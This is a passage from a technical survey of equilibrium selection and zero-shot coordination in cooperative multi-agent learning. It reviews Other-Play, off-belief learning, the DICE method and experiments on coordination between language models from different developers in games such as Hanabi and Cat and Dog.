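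The best score in each row is a lower bound on what the best joint policy achieves, so the other methods fall short of that policy by at least the difference between their score and the best one. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not retrain agents one at a time, but in some tasks the rules alone show what went wrong. In the standard version of Asymmetric Advantages, each cook can reach onions, dishes and a serving counter from its own side of the kitchen. A team that scores 0.3 is therefore not at an equilibrium, since either cook could start making soup alone. The same is true of Coordination Ring if the other cook keeps out of the way. These are optimisation failures, and they probably arise because a cook must complete many steps before getting any reward.

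A score of zero in foraging is harder to classify. If it takes several agents to collect any piece of food and the teammates never go near it, no agent can raise the score alone. The agents' policies are then an equilibrium, and the test would count the result as a selection failure. But the agents may never have collected food together during training, and so had no experience of anything better to select.

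Results also vary a lot between runs of the same method. In Cramped Room, QPLEX has a mean of 86.67 and a spread of 122.57. Three runs with scores of 260, 0 and 0 would produce these figures, although the paper describes five runs per method. When some runs succeed and others score zero, restarting can help, as it did in the small random games of Emmons and colleagues. A good run also shows that the method can represent a better policy than its bad runs found, but not whether the bad runs ended at an equilibrium. Most methods ran with default or published settings, so more tuning might also have closed some of the gaps.

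### DICE and teams of language models

*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) attributes many failures of language-model teams to equilibrium selection. Such teams often fail to beat a single model that answers several times and keeps the best answer. Xie and colleagues argue that a team usually has several workable conventions and no rule for choosing among them, so learning can keep switching between conventions or drift away from good ones.

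The theorem assumes that the team keeps choosing badly. Suppose one equilibrium is worth Δ less than another, and from some point on the team is at the worse one with probability at least p₀ in every round of learning. The expected loss over T further rounds is then at least p₀ΔT. With Δ = 4 and p₀ = 0.25, the team loses at least 1 per round on average. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish whether real teams behave this way. A more general version assumes only that the team keeps scoring badly, whether or not it is at an equilibrium.

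The main evidence comes from a text version of Hanabi played by two frozen copies of a 4-billion-parameter model. A small network for each agent learns to choose high-level actions and text-generation settings. With ordinary best-response learning, performance levelled off and oscillated, which Xie and colleagues interpret as switching between equilibria. Their method, which adds a bonus for randomness to each agent's objective, raised the final score from 14.3 to 18.7.

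However, Xie and colleagues also estimated how much an agent could gain by choosing a better action in the situations it encountered. The average gain was 0.127 for ordinary learning and 0.031 for their method. They treat a team as converged when this figure is below 0.1, so by their own criterion the ordinary learners had not converged. This points more to an optimisation failure than to a bad choice among equilibria, though the estimate relies on learned values, which may be wrong. To show that the team was switching between equilibria, they would have to identify the conventions and show that no agent could do better by deviating alone from any of them.

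A bonus for randomness can in principle remove a worse equilibrium. The bonus is a temperature α times the entropy of the agent's policy, a measure of how random it is. In one of the paper's examples, two agents receive a shared reward of 1 if both choose L, 0.7 if both choose R, and 0 otherwise. This game has three equilibria when α is below about 0.261 and only one when α is above it. Just above that value, each agent plays L about 97.5% of the time and the average reward is about 0.95, roughly 5% below the best possible. But the default temperatures in the paper's experiments were 0.01 and 0.1, which would be too low to remove the worse equilibrium in this game.

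Their general condition for a unique equilibrium is that the lowest temperature exceeds a constant that measures how strongly the agents' choices affect one another. They state that this constant is zero in fully cooperative games, so any positive temperature would guarantee a unique equilibrium. Their own example has a shared payoff and three equilibria at low temperatures, which contradicts this claim.

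Some of the tasks may not have a shared reward. Hanabi does, but the general model gives each agent its own reward and evaluates the team by the sum. In the mathematics tasks, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer, but the description doesn't specify whether this means the group's combined answer or each agent's own. Xie and colleagues argue that agents in a debate randomise to avoid being exploited by their critics. That explanation requires opposing interests, so it can't account for failures in Hanabi.

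Learned coordination made a small difference on reasoning and planning tasks. With one attempt per problem, three agents averaged 78.5% across six benchmarks with fixed settings and 79.8% with learned settings. In some planning tasks, the agents consistently agreed on plans that made sense but violated hard constraints. This could be a worse equilibrium, or the models may not have been good enough at planning. Xie and colleagues attribute the small gains on one planning benchmark to limited planning ability.

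In the original Hanabi, the best fine-tuned team of language models in one study scored 22.8 out of 25. The same study lists scores between 23.9 and 24.1 for neural networks built specifically for the game, when they play with partners they trained with. Those networks can therefore lose at most about one point by reaching a worse equilibrium.

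## Separately trained agents and incompatible conventions

Agents that play almost perfectly with their training partners can play very badly with agents from other training runs. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve Hanabi agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a learning method for cooperative games. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from the other runs.

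In Hanabi, a player can use a hint to show a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. One SAD agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. An agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Either meaning works well if both players use it.

### Self-play and cross-play scores

Suppose one training run produces the joint policy x = (x₁, x₂) and another produces y = (y₁, y₂), where the index is the agent's role, such as first or second player. With J for the expected total reward, as before, the self-play score of x is

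SP(x) = J(x₁, x₂).

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of the two runs as

XP(x, y) = ½ [J(x₁, y₂) + J(y₁, x₂)].

Researchers average self-play (SP) scores over all training runs and cross-play (XP) scores over all pairs of different runs. The gap between these averages measures how much the agents depend on the conventions of their own run. A small gap doesn't guarantee good performance, since agents that always play badly also have one.

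In most tests, the training runs differ only in their random seed. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) adds a stricter measure, held-out cross-play, which pairs agents from different training algorithms.

Zero-shot coordination is coordination between independently developed agents at their first meeting, without further training. Developers may agree beforehand on a general learning rule, but not on policies for a particular game (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*).

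### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two strangers who each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, both receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9. The players have no common names for the levers, so they cannot agree to pull, for example, "the third from the left".

A team that trains by self-play settles on one of the nine levers and scores 1. Two such teams have a 1/9 chance of having settled on the same lever, so their average cross-play score is about 0.11, which is 0.89 below their self-play score.

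Without names, a learning rule has no way to favour one of the nine identical levers, so it must pull each of them equally often. If both players pull the distinct lever with probability x and spread the rest evenly, they earn on average

0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9.

This is 0.11 at x = 0, 0.9 at x = 1, and below 0.9 in between. Two strangers therefore do best by always pulling the 0.9 lever, which is the only one that an algorithm maximising the self-play score would never choose.

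The distinct lever is a good choice only if the partner is likely to choose it too. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent trained as a best response to self-play agents would pull one of the nine others, because the distinct lever would earn it nothing. Suppose the partner pulls the distinct lever with probability r and otherwise pulls a random one of the nine. The distinct lever then earns 0.9r on average and any other lever earns (1 − r)/9, so the distinct lever is better when r exceeds about 11%.

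### Other-Play

Other-Play changes the training objective so that the agents cannot rely on arbitrary labels. It maximises

J_OP(π) = E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine identical levers in any way, but it must leave the 0.9 lever in place.

At the start of each training episode, the program draws a separate relabelling for each agent. Each agent sees the game and chooses its actions under its own labels. The program translates the actions back into the original game, gives the agents the shared reward, and updates their policies as in ordinary self-play. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" meets partners whose lever 3 could be any of the nine, so it earns 0.11 on average. An agent that pulls the distinct lever earns 0.9 every time. Over 30 runs, Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents settled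 on 0.9 and kept that score with partners from other runs.

The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. Other-Play raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. When agents were also trained to predict whether a card is playable, Other-Play raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07. Self-play scores stayed at about 24 throughout. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each type of agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

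The designer has to tell the algorithm which relabellings leave the game unchanged. If one developer overlooks that the nine levers are interchangeable, that developer's agent will pull one of them while its partner pulls the 0.9 lever, and the pair will earn nothing. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding the symmetries of a Dec-POMDP is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure.

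Relabelling also leaves some conventions intact. One Other-Play agent used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't change this rule, and it wouldn't change a rule under which any colour means "play your first card", so two training runs can still learn incompatible conventions.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that such ties can make Other-Play suboptimal. In their two-stage lever game, two agents each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. They receive 1 for a match and -1 for a mismatch, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. The agents have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can guarantee a second match by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

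If both agents follow the same rule, they earn 0.5 on average, because half the time they match in the first round and can use that to match again in the second. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the average is −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues found that Other-Play learned both rules about equally often, so agents from two independent runs earn about 0 on average when paired.

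Their remedy is to train several policies and keep the one with the highest value under an agreed tie-breaking function. In their experiments, this function was a neural network with random weights that both developers generated from the same seed. The method brought cross-play scores close to the optimum in two small games, and they prove that it is optimal if developers share an algorithm but no labels. But they consider it unsatisfactory because a shared random seed is also an arbitrary convention. They propose letting developers share high-level ideas but not seeds, parameters or code, though they admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

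Wolski and colleagues tested whether Other-Play depends on implementation details. They trained 22 versions on the cooperative game Yokai, with eight seeds each, varying the network type, learning-rate schedule and other settings. Among the eleven versions that played well enough to keep, agents averaged 4.89 when paired with agents from the same version and 4.85 when paired with agents from different versions, a difference well within the margin of error. This is encouraging, but one team wrote all the versions, using the same base algorithm. Developers working only from a written description might differ in more important ways, such as which symmetries they include.

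### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, instead look for conventions in the inferences that agents draw from each other's actions. If a partner hints only at playable cards, "this card is green" also comes to mean "play this card". Off-belief learning blocks such inferences by having the agent assume that all past actions came from a fixed policy π₀ and that everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on.

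If τᵢ is everything agent i has seen and done, Q(a | τᵢ) is the expected future reward of action a under these two assumptions. The new policy is

π₁(a | τᵢ) ∝ exp(Q(a | τᵢ)/T),

where T is the temperature, as in Q-learning. If π₀ acts at random, a hint says nothing about the partner's intentions. The agent still learns that the card is green, because that part of the hint is true whoever gives it.

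In games where players take turns, this procedure has only one result for a given π₀ and T. At the last move, the agent's beliefs depend only on π₀. Those beliefs fix the value of every action, and so fix π₁ at that move. The same argument applies to each earlier move in turn, back to the first. Two developers who compute the policy exactly will therefore get the same one.

A small game shows the difference from self-play. Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. Alice can signal with a light without penalty, remove a barrier at a penalty of 5 so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob earns the team 10 for a right guess and −10 for a wrong one, or he can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

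- Under self-play, Alice and Bob agree on a meaning for the light and earn 10. In cross-play, pairs earn 10 or −10, depending on whether the two runs chose the same meaning.
- Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as uninformative. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so he would take the 0.5. Alice gets 0.5 by using the light, 1 by ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 by removing the barrier. She removes it, and the team earns 5 with familiar partners and strangers alike.

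If Alice instead trained against a Bob who will *continue* to act at random, removing the barrier would lose about 4.8 on average and she would end the game. Off-belief learning avoids this because only the past counts as random. (Language models often fail this game too, as Hayler and colleagues found.)

Large games have too many histories to calculate these values exactly, so Hu and colleagues approximate them:

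1. They let π₀ play many games and train a network to predict a player's hidden cards from what that player has seen.
2. At each step of training π₁, the program samples a possible hand from this network and simulates the agent's action there, followed by the partner's reply under the current π₁.
3. The agent learns from the simulated reward instead of the one in the real game.
4. Once π₁ is ready, it can serve as the new π₀, and the process repeats to produce a level 2 agent, then level 3, and so on.

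A level 2 agent assumes that its partner gave hints for the reasons a level 1 agent would have. It can therefore read more into a hint, but independently trained agents should read the same thing into it. These are the average Hanabi scores, including games with a network that imitates human players:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitation of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
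| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents used a different network, so their scores are not directly comparable. Level 1 agents lose about three points in self-play because they avoid conventions, and higher-level agents regain those points with almost no loss in cross-play.

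Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how far agents at each level go beyond the literal content of hints. For every card an agent played, they calculated the probability of failure from the hints and the visible cards, then compared the average with the actual failure rate. Level 1 agents failed 1.6 percentage points less often than predicted, and level 5 agents 21.7 points less often. For people on a website whose community teaches a system of conventions, the difference was 26.2 points. These players did especially well after hints that pointed to a card other than the one touched, a technique that none of the agents had learned to use. An agent could therefore coordinate with other off-belief learners and still miss part of what an experienced human partner means.

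Off-belief learning doesn't need a list of symmetries, but developers have to agree on π₀ and on how many levels to train. Errors can also accumulate across levels. In the pet game, independently trained agents began to diverge at higher levels, even though the exact policy is unique.

The method has a more basic limit in the lever game. Both players act at once, so there are no past actions to reinterpret, and Hu and colleagues note that in one-step games the method is identical to self-play. Agents from separate runs can therefore pick different levers and earn 0.11 on average. Hu and colleagues work around this by having the players choose in sequence, without showing the second player the first choice. But if the second player assumes that the first pulled a random lever, each of the nine identical levers is worth 0.1 and the distinct one only 0.09. The second player then picks at random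 among the nine, and so does the first. The policy is now unique, but the agents earn only 0.11 even with their own training partners, and repeating the process at higher levels does not change the result.

### Clifton and Shah on agreement between developers

In April 2020, a month after Other-Play appeared, two researchers discussed a broader version of this problem on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research. Jesse Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020) considers several "principals", such as companies, that each release an agent to act for them. Clifton argues that even if the principals agree on a welfare function, they still face an equilibrium selection problem, because many combinations of agents may maximise that function.

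He adds a *prior selection problem*. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it sees any evidence. Agents often have private information, and two reasonable agents can start with different priors about what the other knows or intends.

Clifton illustrates this with a threat. Suppose the target would lose 4 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. The target should give in if it thinks the probability that the threatener is committed is above 40%. If the target's estimate is 20% but the threatener believes it is 60%, the threatener commits, the target refuses, and the threat is carried out, which both wanted to avoid. With a common prior, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal and not made the threat.

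Rohin Shah, summarising the post for the Alignment Newsletter, first read it as a case where both principals want to maximise the same function. Clifton replied that the principals will generally have different goals, but that they agree on a fair compromise and their agents punish departures from it. He also pointed out that principals can coordinate so that their agents know whom they are dealing with.

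Shah answered that "in this case you just deploy one agent instead of two". Even if two agents are needed, he argued, principals who can coordinate this well can also set the agents' priors and equilibrium. Selection problems remain only when agents don't know who their partner is, which Shah regards as the root cause. In the published newsletter, he corrected his summary to say that the principals have different goals, but he still gave the same root cause.

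Michael Dennis, later a co-author of Treutlein and colleagues' paper, objected that the world may contain many agents even if having one would be simpler. Having several agents also avoids a single point of failure and a concentration of power. He suggested that developers might be able to coordinate on far fewer situations than their agents could encounter, so an agent may know a good deal about its partner and still fail to coordinate with it. In his view, developers need to agree on priors where they can and build agents that cope when no agreement exists.

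### The arguments in the lever game

Punishment and the choice of a fair compromise are issues for agents with different goals. If two developers agree that their agents will pull a particular lever, they need no punishments to enforce the agreement, because an agent that pulls another lever lowers its own reward from 1 to 0. Threats would not help either, because carrying one out would lower both agents' rewards equally.

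Equilibrium selection remains. The developers agree completely on what they want, yet their score depends on what else they can settle before the agents meet:

| What the developers can settle beforehand | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only the goal, so each trains by self-play | 0.11 |
| A common learning rule, Other-Play | 0.9 |
| A particular lever, using shared names | 1 |
| One agent that pulls for both sides | 1 |

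The first row supports Clifton's claim that agreement on a welfare function is not enough. The last two rows support Shah's reply that full coordination removes the problem. It would also be enough for one agent to know its partner's lever, since it could then pull the same one.

Prior selection can arise with a shared reward too, though without threats. Suppose each developer estimates the probability r that the other's agent will pull the distinct lever, and trains their own agent to pull it only if r is above the 11% threshold. If one estimates 20% and the other 5%, the first developer's agent pulls the distinct lever, the second's pulls one of the nine, and they earn nothing. They would have earned 0.9 if both developers had estimated 20%, but an average of only 0.11 if both had estimated 5%, because both agents would have chosen among the nine. It therefore matters which prior the developers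 share.

Dennis's point also holds. A developer may know that the other agent trained by self-play and will pull one of the nine levers, and still match it only one time in nine. This fits Shah's diagnosis, because the developer still doesn't know something about the partner, namely which lever it will pull.

In practice, they disagree about how much developers can settle in advance. For a single lever game, four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of nine levers. But the developers of two delivery robots would have to foresee every choice the robots must coordinate on and have shared names for the options. If they instead agree on a learning rule such as Other-Play, that one agreement covers many games. Using the rule in the lever game instead of naming a lever lowers the reward by 0.1, and in games with ties, like the two-stage lever game, the rule may still leave the agents with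 incompatible policies.

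## Coordination tests with language models from different developers

The agents in the previous section learned each game by playing it many times, but a language model can read a description of a game and play it immediately. Models from different developers have also learned from much of the same human writing, so they might already share the conventions that separately trained networks lack. In November 2026, Hayler and colleagues tested this on small games with a shared reward. The models often failed to coordinate, sometimes even with copies of themselves.

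### Text agents and code agents

Hayler and colleagues used the models as *text agents* and as *code agents*. A text agent receives a description of the game, its role and what has happened so far, and replies with its next action. A code agent receives only the description of the game and writes a program that plays both roles.

In self-play, a text agent plays with a copy of itself, and a code agent's program plays both sides. For cross-play, Hayler and colleagues paired either two programs that the same model had written separately or agents based on two different models.

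The code agents were GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. To limit costs, only GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast played all nine main games as text agents, and only with copies of themselves. A few newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in one experiment. Developers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

### Cat and Dog

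Most of the detailed evidence comes from Cat and Dog, the pet game from the previous section. Alice can signal with a light, which doesn't affect the shared reward, or remove the wall, which lowers it by 5. Bob's guess raises the reward by 10 if it is right and lowers it by 10 if it is wrong.

Suppose Bob always guesses, and reads the light the way Alice intends with probability m. Signalling then earns

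10m − 10(1 − m) = 20m − 10

on average. That is 10 with a shared convention and 0 if Bob is equally likely to hold either one. Removing the wall guarantees 5, so Alice should signal only if m is above 75%.

Hayler and colleagues prompted each text agent 100 times from the same position to see what it did as Alice:

- Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat. It coordinated well with itself but not with others.
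- Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on whichever pet they saw, which tells Bob nothing.
- GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time and otherwise tended to turn the light on regardless of the pet.
- Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall. As Bob, they declined to guess when they saw only the light.

A possible reason the signals were uninformative is that a text agent decides about one pet at a time. Alice can conclude that the light naturally means "dog" when she sees a dog and "cat" when she sees a cat, without comparing the two cases. A code agent has to write down both cases, and the programs averaged 9.75 when paired with themselves.

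In one game between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning of the light, then turned it on for a cat. GPT-5.2 decided that the light naturally meant "dog" and guessed wrong.

The agents did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy, even though a model with a consistent convention can earn 10 with its copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and almost always turned the light on instead, whichever pet it saw. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3 removed the wall for a dog about half the time, down from over 95%.

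The wording of the game also affected play, although the payoffs stayed the same. When the signals were a red and a blue light instead of "on" and "off", the GPT models removed the wall more often. When the description was in German, Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1.

### Failure rates in nine games

Average scores can hide failures, so Hayler and colleagues also counted the games in which a pair scored at or below a threshold. In one-shot games the threshold is 0. These are the rates for text agents playing with copies of themselves:

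| Game | What the pair has to do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal which pet is there | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-hoc conventions | Signal one of two levers, over ten rounds | 4% | 16% |
| Ad-hoc conventions, permuted | The same, but Alice can't see which signal her button sends | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a hidden card; one code is best | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a hidden card; two codes are equally good | 21% | 20% |
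| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that soon breaks under two | 14% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends through a gap that fits one | 0% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | Pick the same one of several best cells | 34% | 22% |
| Permuted Levers | Pull the same lever, without shared labels | 2% | 2% |

Hayler and colleagues describe the failure rates as high in seven of the nine games, all except Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. Their standard is strict, since they count Grok's 4% failure rate in ad-hoc conventions, two games out of 50, as high. In Cat and Dog, however, Grok averaged −0.75, about what a pair would earn by guessing at random.

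### Programs that fail with other programs

Code agents usually did well in self-play and worse in cross-play. Five of the games have a safe strategy that needs no convention, which gives a useful point of comparison:

| Game | Safe score | Self-play | Two programs, same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ad-hoc conventions | 50 | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
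| Ad-hoc conventions, permuted | 50 | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 8 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 8 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

In three of the five games, pairs of different models would have done better with the safe strategy. Many programs based their conventions on word order, but they used different orders. In the ad-hoc conventions game, one Grok program matched signals to levers in the order of the game description, so a square meant blue. A Gemini program used alphabetical order, so a circle meant blue. Neither program adjusted after mistakes, so this pair would guess wrong in all ten rounds and score −100.

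Alphabetical order can also help programs coordinate. Tiny Hanabi Fixed has two equally good codes, and nearly all programs chose the alphabetical one, matching A to card 1 and C to card 2. They earned more than 8, the safe payoff that an algorithm that ignores labels would choose. In the original Tiny Hanabi, the best code conflicts with alphabetical order. Some programs followed the payoffs and others followed the alphabet, and the cross-play score fell to 6.5.

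In Permuted Levers, self-play was worse than cross-play for some models. Two players choose among five levers for ten rounds, and each sees the levers under its own private numbering. One Claude program starts with lever 1. It switches to its partner's lever if that lever has a higher number than its own, and otherwise stays. If two copies start on different levers, each sees the other on a higher number, so they swap. Each then sees the other on lever 1 and stays where it is for the rest of the game. The copies succeed only if their first choices match, which happens one time in five, so they average 2 points. Claude's programs averaged 2.27 in self-play.

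If one player had stayed while the other switched, they would have matched from the second round on and averaged 9.2. Pairs of separately written Claude programs averaged 9.18, so one program probably stayed while the other switched.

### Reasoning effort and newer models

More reasoning did not reliably help in Cat and Dog. GPT-5 mini's score with a copy of itself fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, a drop of a little over twice its standard error. With more reasoning, the model more often concluded that a shared convention existed. Grok 4.1 Fast's score went from 1.20 to −0.75 and then to 0.41 as effort increased, which could be chance.

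Three newer models removed the wall more often at high effort than at low effort, but to very different degrees:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.2 but removed the wall far less often. These figures measure choices, not rewards. A model that signals consistently could still score well when paired with copies of itself, but not with unfamiliar partners that use the opposite code.

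### Written principles of coordination

Other-Play and off-belief learning work only if developers agree on a learning rule in advance. Hayler and colleagues propose an equivalent for language models, a short text called a *coordination-friendly definition* that every developer adds to the prompt. Under their handwritten version, the agent must reject any action that relies on a signalling convention or role assignment that could be swapped for an equivalent one. This rule is close to the idea behind Other-Play.

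The text solved Cat and Dog for text agents. In a test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, every pairing scored exactly 5 in all five of its games. Without the text, pairs of different models averaged 2.9. When the agents instead saw examples of good coordination from other games, the average was 4.8, but some pairs still lost 10 points in individual games.

Elsewhere the results were mixed. The text lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2's in five. But in ad-hoc conventions, which rewards building a code over the ten rounds, it stopped both models from doing so, and their scores fell from 95.8 and 82.7 to the safe score of 50. In Brittle Bridge, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each agent waited for the other to go first. Its average score still improved from −150 to −16, since waiting loses far fewer points than collapsing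 the bridge.

Code agents gained less. Cross-play scores between different models rose from −0.5 to 4.5 in Cat and Dog but fell from 9.5 to 7.1 in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where the text discouraged the alphabetical code that had worked.

Hayler and colleagues also had a language model evolve such a text. The model proposed changes, and a program kept those that improved cross-play between Grok's programs in Brittle Bridge and in Cat and Dog. The resulting text is about two thirds shorter than the handwritten version and advises actions that would still make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. As a text agent, Grok did better with it than with the handwritten version, and other models' programs improved modestly in cross-play with each other. Neither text helped in a small version of Hanabi.

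### Mixed teams in Hanabi

A study of full-sized Hanabi suggests the opposite. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points out of 25, and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. When one Grok 3 Mini joined one to four copies of o4-mini, the average was between the two. By contrast, the separately trained SAD agents in the previous section did far worse with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones. The mixed-team result for language models comes from a single pair of models, and Ramesh and colleagues call it preliminary.

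One explanation is that these models had few conventions that could conflict. Level 1 off-belief agents score well, at about 21 points, using only the literal content of hints, so teams with 11 to 15 points were probably losing most of their points for reasons other than conventions, such as losing track of the cards. When Ramesh and colleagues supplied deductions about each card and some strategy advice, o4-mini gained about 3.7 points and Grok 3 Mini about 2.1. A teammate that keeps better track of the cards helps the team even without shared conventions.

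The scoring used by Ramesh and colleagues also softens failures, since a team that loses all its lives keeps the points it has earned. In the small version that Hayler and colleagues used, one wrong card ends the game with a score of 0. In one of those games, Gemini 3 Pro hinted at the number 1 to point out a playable red card, but the hint also applied to a useless yellow 1. GPT-5.2 assumed that a good partner hints only at playable cards and played the yellow 1, so the team scored 0.

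### Measuring conventions directly

A fall in cross-play performance shows that agents relied on conventions, but not which ones. In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal tried to identify these conventions by calculating the *convention gap* (the difference between predicted and actual failure rates, from the previous section) separately for each type of situation.

For level 5 off-belief agents, one situation contributes 75% of the total gap. When an agent plays a card immediately after a colour hint, the literal information implies a 41.1% chance of failure, but the play fails only 0.8% of the time. The agents evidently treat a colour hint as an instruction to play. (A positive gap is not proof of a convention, because a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards also produces one.)

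The size of a gap doesn't show how much a convention is worth, because agents can replace one convention with another as long as some remain available. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked these immediate plays, the agents often played the same cards a turn later and lost only 2 of their 24 points. Forbidding them to play cards known only by colour lowered their score by 5.8 points. When the eight situations that contributed most to the gap were blocked one at a time, the agents lost 0.8 points in total. They lost 1.8 points when all eight were blocked together.

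Fukushima and Puphal studied people and off-belief agents, not language models. Applying their calculation to the games of Ramesh and colleagues could test the explanation above. If the teams relied mostly on literal content, their gap should be small. But the total gap could also be small if the teams used conventions, because poor plays reduce it.

### Obvious choices and conversation

Language models coordinate better when one option stands out. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The players tried to choose the same answer without communicating. The models roughly matched people on the Amsterdam questions and did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Asking the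 models for the most culturally relevant option closed the gap. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often produced a long argument and then picked the first option in a shuffled list.

Hint-Guess, another game that Hayler and colleagues used, also has natural answers. One player shows a card to hint at which card the other should pick. Text agents from four developers won every game in three of the four types of situation, and 92% of games in the hardest type. Cat and Dog has no natural answer, since neither meaning of the light stands out to everyone.

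Language models often fail to coordinate even when they can talk freely. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which two agents each see half of a maze and have to agree on every move through open dialogue. Most of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. In one failed game, one agent gave coordinates as row and column and the other read them as column and row. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with their own copies than with each other, so a mixed pair's score does not always fall between the scores its members get with their own copies.

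The opening message mattered most. GPT-4.1 mini and the stronger o3 together scored 0.77 out of 1 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. o3 usually spelled out a coordinate system when it opened, but partly copied its partner's looser style when it came second. Agents that can talk can therefore create a convention on the spot, but Davidson and colleagues found that weaker models often didn't try.

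### Misjudging the partner or overlooking the problem

Hayler and colleagues suggest two causes for the failures in Cat and Dog. The agents may reason poorly about how a partner will read a signal, or they may not notice that no shared convention exists. The experiments cannot distinguish these causes, because both lead Alice to use the light. The causes also overlap, since Alice will overestimate the chance that Bob understands her if she overlooks the missing convention.

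In its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro stated that the choice of meaning was arbitrary but signalled anyway, so it had noticed the problem in that game. The instructions for code agents even warned that incompatible conventions often cause failures. Many agents were also reluctant to lose 5 points by removing the wall, which may be a third cause. The success of the written principles does not identify the cause, because an agent can follow a rule against arbitrary signals without understanding its partner any better.

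A more direct test would ask Alice, before she moves, how likely Bob is to read the light her way. Signalling is the better choice only if that probability is above 75%. If Alice signals after estimating 90%, she has misjudged Bob, but if she signals after estimating 50%, she knows the risk and is making a poor decision. A second version could state outright that the players share no convention. If Alice then removed the wall much more often, her earlier failure was probably due in large part to overlooking the lack of a convention.

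## The difficulty of finding an exact equilibrium among many agents

In the last two sections, agents failed because each had to guess what an unfamiliar partner would do. A planner that chooses actions for the whole team doesn't have to guess, and given the full payoff table of a common-payoff game, it can find an equilibrium by picking the largest entry. But with n agents and m actions each, the table has mⁿ entries.

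Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Scanning the payoff table is fast by this standard because the table is the input. Finding an ordinary equilibrium of a common-payoff game can therefore be hard only if the game is described in a form much shorter than its table.

### Compact descriptions

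In a *network coordination game*, each agent is a node of a graph, and each edge is a two-player common-payoff game between the agents it joins. An agent picks one action, uses it on all its edges, and earns the sum of their payoffs:

Uᵢ(a) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ),

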